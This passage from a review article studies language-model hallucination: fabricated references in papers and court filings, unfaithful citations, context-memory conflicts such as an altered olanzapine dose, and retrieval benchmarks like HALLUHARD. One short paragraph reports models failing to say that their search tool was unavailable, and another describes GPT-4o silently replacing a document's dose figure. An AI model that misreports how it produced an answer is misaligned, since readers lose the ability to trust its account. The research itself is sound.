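Some real works still had no match. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, however, the unmatched share was fairly stable, so the researchers treated it as the rate of ordinary mistakes and attributed the later excess to language models. They compared references to the same journals over time, so a shift towards poorly indexed journals would not by itself look like hallucination. If $\epsilon_t$ is the excess rate in month $t$ and $R_t$ the number of references, the estimated number of hallucinated ones is

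$$N_t=R_t\,\epsilon_t$$

The method estimates what share of unmatched references are hallucinated, but it can't identify which ones. If 0.3% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.7% are now, the excess is 0.4 points, so about 57% of today's unmatched references are hallucinated. To test the method's estimates, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each archive. Zhao and colleagues report in their supplement that the estimated shares fell within the margin of error of the manual results for all four archives.

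By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The 2025 total of 146,932 references is less exact than it looks, because the data end in August and the researchers projected the remaining months from an exponential curve. They also examined only a tenth of PubMed Central's papers, and that archive accounts for nearly two thirds of the August total, apparently after they scaled up the count from that tenth.

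The true number could well be higher, because the matching rules are lenient and a real title with invented authors passes. The evidence that language models are responsible is indirect but fairly strong. The rise came after ChatGPT's release and was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.441).

The invented references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Rates were higher for small teams and less experienced authors. Last authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Prominent people tend to be listed as authors in the invented references, which probably makes the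 references more believable. When the listed names belonged to real scientists, they had 69% more publications than scientists listed in comparable real references.

Rates of bad references in published papers were highest in the social sciences and computer science. In Naser's audit, by contrast, models made the fewest errors on artificial intelligence and language processing (26.6%) and the most on structural engineering (50.1%). Both findings could be right, because the rate in published papers also depends on how many authors use a model and how carefully they check its output. Computer scientists may get better references from models and still publish more bad ones because they use models more.

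Editors and moderators remove few non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass moderation, which isn't designed to audit reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Google Scholar now lists a growing number of works that exist only in other papers' reference lists, so finding a title there no longer proves that the work exists.

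An audit in *The Lancet* found the same trend but far fewer cases. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million checked, or about one in 24,000. The PubMed Central estimate for August 2025 is about one in 370.

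Part of the gap arises because the *Lancet* total includes 2023, when such references were still rare, but the audit's method probably matters more. According to *Practical Neurology*, the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers. An invented paper has no identifier unless the model or the author attaches one that belongs to another work, so the exclusion probably removed most of the invented references. The auditors also tested whether the references they flagged were really fabricated, but they did not measure how many fabricated references they missed.

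Invented references also turn up in court filings. Zhao and colleagues cite a New York Times report from April 2026 in which a top law firm attributed errors in a filing to AI hallucinations. They suspect such errors are more common in legal filings than in science, which has better indexes, but they didn't count errors in filings. The frequently quoted rates of legal hallucinations, from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, come from testing models on federal court cases and don't measure the share of filings that contain an error.

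### What experts notice

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers who know a subject well notice bad references. Ten scientists and engineers, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them. A system built on Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, answered the questions from passages of those papers. The experts first commented freely on the answers, then checked them again with a 34-question checklist of error types.

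Only one expert noticed invented citation details without prompting, and only because the error was in the expert's own name. With the checklist, eight found such errors according to the paper's table of results, though the text names only five. All ten noticed without help that the system had misinterpreted a paper, and the checklist added no one. The experts evidently read for content and trusted the references. The researchers suggest that many did not know that models invent citations, and that checking them took too much time.

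The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist, because the experts always used it on a second reading and no group reread the answers without it. The study also doesn't report how many of the ten experts received an answer with a false citation. It still shows that expertise alone is a weak safeguard, since these readers were judging answers about papers they had written. The experts found answering all 34 checklist questions tiring, but a single question such as "Does this reference exist?" takes little effort.

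### Real sources that do not support the claim

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, a program that measures content failures in medical answers. It generates medical questions, splits each answer into statements, downloads the cited web pages and has a language model judge whether they support each statement. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a test of five models with 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The judging model agreed with the consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

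An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), defines two measures: the share of statements that at least one source in the answer supports, and the share of answers in which every statement has support. The first is lenient because the supporting source can be one the answer cites for a different claim. For example, the correct growth rate of 14.0%, cited to page 14, would pass if the answer also cited the page with the revenue figures for another claim.

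According to *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health information, SourceCheckup showed that valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even when the model had retrieved documents. The paper adds that a source can support a claim and still be inadequate for a medical decision, for example because it concerns a different group of patients.

A single document can contain several kinds of citation error. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026) had GPT and Gemini models draft updates to a guideline on a rare lymphoma. GPT's drafts cited 12 invented studies, consistently swapped first and last authors, and took the wrong data from studies 15 times. Of the study results they stated explicitly, GPT reported 16 of 26 correctly (62%) and Gemini 20 of 23 (87%). Both models also described modest treatment effects as "practice-changing". This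 error is subtler, because the study exists and the treatment had an effect, but the effect was too small to justify the claim.

Research-report tools, which search the web at length and then write a long answer with citations, have similar problems. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested several of these tools by making two tables for each answer, one showing which sources the answer cites for each statement and the other showing which sources support it. Comparing the tables separates statements that no listed source supports, which need new evidence or deletion, from statements supported by a listed source other than the one cited, which need only a corrected citation.

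Between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the tool, and a large share of statements had no support in any listed source. These results date from September 2025, and current tools may do better. They can't be compared directly with the medical measures, because a tool whose citations are all accurate can still leave many claims without a source.

### Citations attached afterwards

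A citation can be correct even though the model would have written the same sentence without the source. Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalization* for cases where the model answers from parametric memory and then looks for a passage that fits. They call a citation *faithful* only if the passage was in the context, supports the statement and causally influenced what the model wrote. Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations cannot meet the last condition.

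Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents, which writes its answer and citations in one go. They had it answer questions from Wikipedia passages, copied a few words of the answer into a different passage and asked again. They took a citation of the altered passage as a sign that the model was matching words rather than using evidence. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was a random one, in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

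Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run without the copied words. In one of their examples, the model correctly says that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites an article about Ledger. When the researchers append "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gives the same answer but cites that summary, although the Ledger article is still in its context.

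When the passages were relevant but uncited, the citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are well below 57%, but the two studies used different models and copied different amounts of text. Wallat and colleagues also focused on answers that repeated the original statement, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers.

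The control casts doubt on the 55%. When Khan and Bhuyan added the copied words to passages that the model had cited for another sentence, it cited them somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time. It cited them every time without the copied words, because the researchers had selected passages that it cited. A high rate on such passages is therefore not evidence of post-rationalization unless the test checks which sentence the citation belongs to.

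Khan and Bhuyan describe their main result as roughly one citation in seven being unfaithful, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. The original citation to the Ledger article was correct, and the model may well have used that article. The experiment shows only that the citation is easy to move. The rate could also be too low, because a model that answers from memory may keep citing the right article after the change. A more direct test would alter the evidence itself, for example by changing 2025 revenue in the company's report from 48,210 to 49,210. If the model still answers 48,210 and cites that page, the figure did not come from the page.

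Training a model to find correct answers did not make its citations harder to move. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two had about the same rates as the original model, and the third did slightly worse. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. This is unsurprising, because a reward based only on the answer is the same whichever passage the model cites.

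## Failures to handle contradictory information

A *contradiction-handling failure* is a wrong answer caused by weighing conflicting evidence badly rather than lacking evidence. For example, suppose someone changes 2025 revenue in the invented company's report from 48,210 to 49,210. A model asked for the report's figure fails in this way if it answers 48,210 from memory instead of using the figure in its context. A model can also make the opposite mistake, accepting a misprinted figure from the report when it remembers the true one and the user wants the truth.

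### Knowledge conflict and distribution shift

Besides setting the context against parametric memory, a knowledge conflict can arise within either of them. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller adopt a division into three forms from an earlier survey. Suppose the company announced 2025 revenue of 47,900 in January, and its audited report gave 48,210 in March:

| Conflict | Example |
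|---|---|
| Context against memory | The model learned 47,900 in training and has the audited report in its context |
| Document against document | The context includes both the announcement and the report |
| Memory against itself | The training text included both figures, and the model gives one or the other depending on how the user words the question |

Documents in a large collection often contradict each other. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers first counted 16 answers as model errors, then traced them to contradictions in the document collection. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) notes that researchers have often created such contradictions artificially, by swapping names or having a model write the passages.

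A *distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the inputs it meets in use. An unfamiliar report layout can be a shift without a contradiction, while a misprint in a familiar kind of report can be a contradiction without a shift. Facts that changed after training involve both. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina's men's football team, world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before the final learned that Argentina were the champions, which contradicts a later news report in its context.

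The handling of contradictions under distribution shift doesn't seem to be an established field, and the nearest body of work is research on knowledge conflict. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, survey hallucination and distribution shift in separate chapters, and discuss training on deliberately altered passages under distribution shift. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) comes closest to studying contradictions and distribution shift together. It tested models on altered passages from a question set they had not trained on, and found that the models still relied mainly on the passages when the search system was good.

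### Missing evidence and misused evidence

The argument for separating this fault from invention has four premises:

1. A model invents a claim when neither its context nor its training supports the claim.
2. In a contradiction-handling failure, the model has evidence for the right answer, but something else in its context or memory favours a wrong one.
3. To prevent an invented claim, someone has to supply the missing evidence or get the model to abstain.
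4. To prevent a contradiction-handling failure, someone has to change how the model weighs the evidence it already has.

If all four premises hold, a remedy can fix one fault without fixing the other. Only the last two premises need evidence, because the first two are definitions.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested a remedy aimed at weighing. They took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name, so that in one passage the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. Let $p_o$ be the share of cases in which the model still gives the original answer, and $p_s$ the share in which it gives the substitute. Their measure is the memorization ratio:

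$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Adding altered passages to the training data cut this ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions. Accuracy on unaltered passages from a different source, news articles, rose from 21.4% to 25.8%. On the unaltered training questions it fell from 70.9% to 64.9%. (The paper prints this as a loss of 5 points, but it is 6.)

Such training teaches a model to rely on the passage. It doesn't supply facts that the passage and the model both lack, so it can't be expected to stop a model from inventing a birthday. Abstention is the natural remedy for invention but a poor one for conflicts between the passage and the model's memory. Longpre and colleagues found that their model was usually less confident when the two conflicted, so a confidence threshold would catch some of these errors. But the model would then decline to answer a question that the passage answers.

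### A test with three conditions

To tell the faults apart, a tester can ask the same question without a document, with a document that agrees with the model's memory, and with one that contradicts it. Suppose the tester wants the revenue figure in the document, and that 48,210 is the figure the model would have learned if it learned one at all. Each fault then predicts a different pattern:

| Behaviour | No document | Document gives 48,210 | Document gives 49,210 |
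|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 48,210 or "I don't know" | 48,210 | 49,210 |
| Invents a figure when it lacks evidence | A figure that tends to change between tries | 48,210 | 49,210 |
| Clings to memory | 48,210 on every try | 48,210 | 48,210 |
| Misreads documents | 48,210 or "I don't know" | Often another figure from the page | Often another figure from the page |

If the tester instead asks the model to rely on its own knowledge, 48,210 becomes the right answer in the last column. A model that has learned 48,210 but answers 49,210 has then copied the document's error. The tester therefore has to specify in the instructions which source takes precedence, or nobody can score the result.

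Asking the question without a document shows whether the model can answer from memory. In experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, small models almost never preferred their memory to a false statement about who wrote a book. For the smaller models, this does not show that they favor context over memory, because without the false statement they could not name a single author correctly. Adding a document that agrees with the model's memory helps detect reading problems, since a model that misreports both the agreeing and the contradicting document probably has trouble reading them.

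On the health questions in *HealthContradict* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B kept a wrong answer despite a correct document in 66.5% of cases, and gave up a right answer for a wrong document in 58.7%. The rates were 38.3% and 31.9% for Meditron3-8B, a medical model built on Llama 3.1 8B. *MemoReason* (2026) tests how a model's performance is affected by what it remembers about familiar names. It replaces those names in a document, leaves the question and the reasoning steps unchanged, and compares performance on the two versions.

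Answers don't always fit the patterns in the table. The models of Longpre and colleagues often gave neither the original answer nor the substitute. Of 40 such answers the researchers examined, 19 appeared nowhere in the passage. When one passage was altered to give the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", the model changed its answer from "The Crazy Chicken" to "the oiled bird". A contradiction can thus lead to an answer that looks invented, and a tester could trace it to the contradiction only by comparing the conditions.

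### Why the early experiments disagreed

Before the extra training, Longpre and colleagues' models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, reverted to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and those trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. These rates cover only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. On familiar questions, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

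This behaviour was less common on unfamiliar questions. The ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers also appeared in the training set and 1.5% on the rest. A distribution shift therefore doesn't automatically make a model rely on its memory, probably because the model has less relevant memory to use.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models could be highly receptive to documents that contradicted their own answers. They suspected that swapping a name in a passage makes the alteration easy to notice, because the rest of the text may not fit. For example, a passage changed to call London the capital of the United States may still mention the Washington Monument. So they had ChatGPT write complete passages supporting a wrong answer, such as Néma being the capital of the Kingdom of France. When they tried both methods on the same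 models, the models often kept their own answers if a name had been swapped but mostly followed the coherent passages.

The 96% figure that later papers quote for how often models followed these passages fits only ChatGPT on one question set. When the context contained two passages that contradicted its memory, ChatGPT kept its own answer in 3.7% of cases, counting only answers that took one side or the other. Under the same condition, GPT-4 kept its answer in 8.9% of cases and PaLM 2, a Google model, in 15.8%.

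When the context contained one passage supporting GPT-4's original answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 kept that answer in 65.4% of cases. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The label fits ChatGPT less well, because it kept its answer in only 43.0% of cases and chose the contradicting passage more often than not. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama 2 7B kept its answer in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when it came last. A preference for the original answer can't explain this difference, because the evidence was the same in both orders.

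### When the task decides which source is right

Both teams treated the document as the source to follow. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) varied the instruction, with some prompts telling the model to use only a given passage and others telling it to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge. The researchers first identified the model's own answer to a question by asking it, in several wordings, to accept or reject candidate answers. They then gave it a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. One question asked for the most common occupation in a place called Kodimunai. If the model's answer was fishing, the plausible contradiction named fields such as IT, medicine and engineering.

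When GPT-5.2 had to rely on its own belief, it got 89.2% right with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it had to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. The same model therefore followed documents it should have ignored and ignored documents it should have followed. (Sun and colleagues call the 31 points the largest such gap among the six models, but their detailed results show a drop of about 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B.)

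Contradictions had little effect when the models only had to copy out the sentence containing the answer. The models could evidently find that sentence, so the failures seem to arise when they turn it into an answer.

No single adjustment improved accuracy both when the passage should decide the answer and when the model's own belief should. Sun and colleagues added an explanation to the plausible passages of why the contradicting answer was right. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% when the passage should decide, but lowered it from 25.7% to 4.1% when the model's own belief should. A model changed to follow documents more closely will probably also follow false ones more often.

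The conflict also affects automatic judges. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 50 answers against a reference. It agreed with human graders less than they did with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). In one case, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer was "Yes". GPT-4o marked a response based on the passage as wrong because the advice was dangerous, although it was told to compare the response with the reference.

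### Attempts to predict the winner

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tries to reconcile these results by dividing the experiments into three regimes. When a model sees a single document, the document's quality should matter most. When the model has already committed to an answer and then sees a contradicting document, the outcome should depend on how well the model knows the fact. When the instructions name the source to use, they should override both the document's quality and the model's knowledge.

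The experiments used questions about films, books and people, each with a one-sentence false claim. The table shows how often three of the five models adopted the false claim:

| Situation | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim comes before the question | 98.4% | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| The model has already answered, then sees the claim | 84.0% | 85.1% | 96.0% |
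| Instructions to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instructions to use its own knowledge | 6.1% | 7.6% | 11.8% |

The instructions clearly had the largest effect. Two models with downloadable weights followed them less well. When told to use their own knowledge, Llama 4 Maverick still adopted the false claim in 50.6% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%. The subject's fame also mattered once a model had committed to an answer. GPT-5.5 then accepted 94.6% of false claims about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones.

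Jeripity Venkata's reconciliation of Longpre and colleagues with Xie and colleagues is weaker. It attributes their differing results to the coherence of the documents, which Jeripity Venkata acknowledges not varying. Xie and colleagues had already proposed that explanation and compared the two kinds of passage themselves. Jeripity Venkata also credits Longpre and colleagues with finding that seven models ignored the document about 47% of the time, but that figure does not appear in their paper. Another supposed contradiction is between Xie and colleagues and a second paper, but the reference for the second paper gives the identifier of Xie and colleagues' own.

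The effect of a subject's fame is also hard to interpret. Without a document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. For many obscure subjects, a model that adopted the document's answer may have been replacing a guess rather than something it had learned, which is the right behavior. Jeripity Venkata's main analysis did not include whether a model answered correctly without a document.

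Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models tended to answer from memory (Warsaw) rather than from the prompt (London). In 17 of the 31 models, answers from memory were also more common for better-known countries, but this effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Post-training did not change the rate of answers from memory in a consistent direction. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it made the Qwen3 models answer from memory 12.7 points less often and the instruction-tuned Ministral models 20.9 points more often.

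Small changes of wording had larger effects. Replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" for the model to complete changed how often it relied on memory by up to 95 points (80 in the abstract). Adding a fluent passage that supported the false claim made all 31 models more likely to accept it, by a median of 19 points. This is more direct evidence for the coherence explanation than Jeripity Venkata's experiments provide. But irrelevant text sometimes also raised acceptance. In one Pythia model, a passage about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised it from 29% to 93%, though in other model families similar text often lowered it.

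Most of these models are small, and sentence completion is an unusual way to use a chat model, so the 95 points may not carry over to ordinary conversations. A percentage from one prompt template is also weak evidence of how a model will treat a contradictory document in general. The safest finding across these studies is that explicit instructions about which source to use make a large difference, although even GPT-5.2 did not follow them reliably.

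### When a strong association beats the prompt

Evidence in a prompt may compete with a model's habit rather than with a fact it remembers. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because people usually walk such short distances, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

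Hu and colleagues model this as a contest between two paths to an answer. Write $z$ for the prompt, $y^*$ for the right answer and $y_s$ for the answer that the habit suggests. Let $\pi^*$ and $\pi_s$ be the frequencies of the corresponding associations in the training text. Under their assumptions, roughly,

$$\frac{P(y_s\mid z)}{P(y^*\mid z)}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*}$$

so the wrong answer wins if its association is common enough. One of the assumptions is that the prompt does not change the balance between the two paths. That comes close to assuming the result, since the question is whether the model takes account of the prompt. Hu and colleagues restrict the simple version to cases where the two cues rarely occur together in training.

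The first part of the two-part TrapQA test consists of 500 everyday choices in which an obvious action conflicts with a constraint in the prompt. In one, a payroll department scans receipts, while a toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund. Asked what to submit to payroll, a model wrongly chose the original over a copy. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. In many questions the constraint is implied more than stated, so some errors may be failures to draw an inference.

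The second part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. The model reads a description that fits both, then a fact that rules one out, and has to choose between them. Given only the names, models chose wrongly in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. At its low reasoning setting, Claude made 699 errors, and in 60.7% of them it answered both separate questions correctly, so it had the knowledge it needed but did not apply it. Across all models and settings, both separate answers were wrong in at most 5.5% of the errors.

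This part also shows a limit of the premise that correcting misused evidence requires changing how a model weighs it. Error rates fell to between 0% and 3.4% when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, and six of the eight configurations made no errors. Supplying these facts helped even though the models already knew many of them. More evidence can therefore help a model that fails to use what it remembers, though it is less likely to help one that ignores a document already in its prompt. More reasoning also helped some models, and cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%.

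Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. This does not support the simplest version of the theory, in which models just pick the more famous name. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a particular person and a particular attribute, such as an award. They could not measure how often such links occur in the training text, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

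### An altered drug dosage

A model that "corrects" a dose in a document is a good test of the distinction between wrong numbers and failures to handle contradictory information, because its error is both. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered answers in documents by different amounts and asked models to answer questions from the altered documents. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders, which the unaltered medical reference page gave as 30 mg.

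| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| No document | 20 mg |
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

When the page gave 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, which matches neither the page nor the correct maximum, so it is a wrong-number error by either standard. If the user wanted the page's figure, the answer is also a contradiction-handling failure, because GPT-4o replaced that figure with the one it gave from memory. Both labels can apply because the first describes the visible error and the second describes how it came about. The experiment had no page giving 20 mg, so it didn't test a page that agreed with GPT-4o's memory, but GPT-4o answered correctly from the unaltered page, which shows that it could read the dose.

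If the user wanted a safe dose, GPT-4o was right to reject the page's figure of 300 mg, but wrong to substitute another without comment, because the user would never learn that the page contained a dangerous error. A reply that gave the page's figure and said it was implausibly high would have served both users. With the 45 mg page, GPT-4o made the opposite mistake and repeated a dose 50% above the true maximum.

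Across all 1,294 questions, models were less likely to accept an altered answer the further it was from the truth. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31.3%. The paper calls this rate "context bias", but it also reports a context bias of 30.4% for GPT-4o. The second figure is half as large because its denominator seems to include an equal number of cases in which only the document was right.

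Wu and colleagues also tried changing only how the model's memory and the document are weighed against each other. Their program compares the model's answers with and without the document, and keeps the one with higher confidence relative to the model's usual confidence in that condition. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on questions where exactly one source was right, but it also raised the rate at which GPT-4o rejected correct documents from 2.1% to 8.5%. If neither source has the right answer, the program can only choose between two wrong ones. The models tested are from 2024, and current ones may balance the two sources differently.

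### Whether this is a kind of hallucination

Huang and colleagues count "context inconsistency", an answer that conflicts with a supplied document, as a faithfulness hallucination. Under their scheme, a model hallucinates if it answers 20 mg when the page gives 300 mg, or 48,210 when the altered report gives 49,210. Longpre and colleagues also call over-reliance on memory "the cause of hallucinations", and Hu and colleagues apply the term to the errors in TrapQA.

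That use of the word is reasonable, but context inconsistency describes how an answer relates to a document and does not specify the cause. A model that reads revenue from the wrong column also contradicts the report, even if it learned nothing about the company in training. A model that repeats 45 mg from an altered page is faithful to the document, so context inconsistency does not cover that error, even though the model may have learned the correct figure in training.

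The right remedy depends on the cause. Training on altered passages should make a model less likely to answer 48,210 from memory. It would probably not help much when a model picks the wrong column, and it could make a model more likely to repeat the 45 mg.

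## What retrieval and web search change

Retrieval is the obvious remedy for invented claims because it supplies evidence the model lacks. A program searches a document collection or the web and puts the results into the context before the model answers. A model that learned nothing about the invented company in training can then copy the 2025 revenue of 48,210 from the annual report. But each step that retrieval adds between the question and the answer can introduce an error.

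### From query to citation

The model first turns the user's question into a search query. A search engine returns a list of results, and the model picks the ones worth opening. A program cuts the text of those pages into blocks and inserts the most relevant blocks into the context. The model then writes its answer and attaches citations. Suppose again that the company announced 2025 revenue of 47,900 in January and gave 48,210 in its audited report in March. If someone asks for the latest annual revenue, these errors are possible:

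| Step | What goes wrong | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model searches for the wrong year | $42.3 million, the 2024 figure |
| Search | The engine returns the January announcement but not the report | $47.9 million, with a citation that supports it |
| Selection | The model opens a magazine article that misquotes the report | The magazine's figure, correctly cited |
| Insertion | The program cuts the revenue table off from its heading, "in thousands of dollars" | $48,210 |
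| Answer | The model reads the table correctly but adds that a new plant raised sales | A correct figure and an invented claim |
| Citation | The model cites page 14, which is about pensions | A correct figure and a content failure |

Errors in search and selection are hard to notice because the cited source does contain the claim. A reader who opens the January announcement will find 47,900 there.

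The search can also fail altogether. OpenAI gives its models tasks that need a web search while the search tool is unavailable, and counts how often the final message doesn't mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The ratio alone doesn't show how common the omission is in either model. When it happens, the reader will assume that an answer from memory came from the web.

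Giving a model the right document lets a tester measure how well it answers separately from how well it searches. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) did this in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests from Google. They supplied documents of up to 32,000 tokens and told models to use nothing else. An answer passed only if it dealt with the request and the document supported all its claims. Even with the document supplied, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed only 74.2% of the time, GPT-5 69.6% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%.

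Those rates are rough because the automatic judges were weak. On 320 test answers, the two judges with the best balanced scores were correct 76% and 72% of the time. A judge that passed every answer would have been correct about 79% of the time while catching no errors.

### HALLUHARD with and without search

HALLUHARD, the test on long conversations, has the most detailed comparison of the same models with and without search. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault had said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. One programming question is a request for five Scala libraries that implement a particular protocol. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, so that the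 papers could have been in the models' training data. Half of those papers had 5 to 30 citations, and the other half had more than 1,000.

A second language model reads the conversation after each of the model's first two answers and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, which gives up to 1,500 checked claims per field. In programming they used all 200, for 600 responses.

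They ran two models both ways. Gemini's search returned links that the judge could not open, and the open-weight models had no built-in search. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, or of responses for programming:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
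| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search cut the average by half for Opus and by 29% for GPT-5.2. Both models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

The two increases, for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus in programming, are too small to show that search did harm. With about 1,500 claims on each side, chance could easily produce a gap of 2.1 points. When Fan and colleagues ran another model, GLM-4.7, at three temperature settings, its rate in law was 67.7%, 64.6% and 69.4%, with no consistent trend. Chance could also explain the increase for Opus, most of which comes from one programming language, Elixir, where the rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%. The results do make a large benefit from search unlikely in these two cases. But search can help in both fields, since it halved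 GPT-5.2's rate in programming and cut Opus's rate in law by a quarter.

Search also lowers these rates partly because of what the test counts as an error. The judge checks whether the cited source exists and supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. A model that cited the January announcement for revenue of 47,900 would pass. Fan and colleagues intend this, since they treat retrieving irrelevant documents as a separate failure from hallucination. But the test therefore mostly misses errors in the query, search and selection steps, which only a model with search can make.

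### Real papers that do not support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report reference failures and content failures separately. A claim whose reference doesn't exist nearly always fails on content too, because there is nothing to support it. The last column removes this overlap. It follows from the other three and gives the share of claims that failed on content among those with a sound reference:

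| Model | Reference failure | Content failure | Either | Content failure, given a sound reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 24% |

Search nearly eliminated bad references for both models, but its effect on content differed much more between them. The share of all claims that had a sound reference that didn't support them fell from 45% to 23% for Opus, but only from about 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's content failures did fall overall, mostly because fewer of its claims cited a missing or misidentified paper.

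Fan and colleagues give an example of such a claim, that the test SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim cites a real paper and the reference details are correct, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues suggest that titles recur across the web, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. So a model may be able to confirm that a paper exists but still have to guess what it contains.

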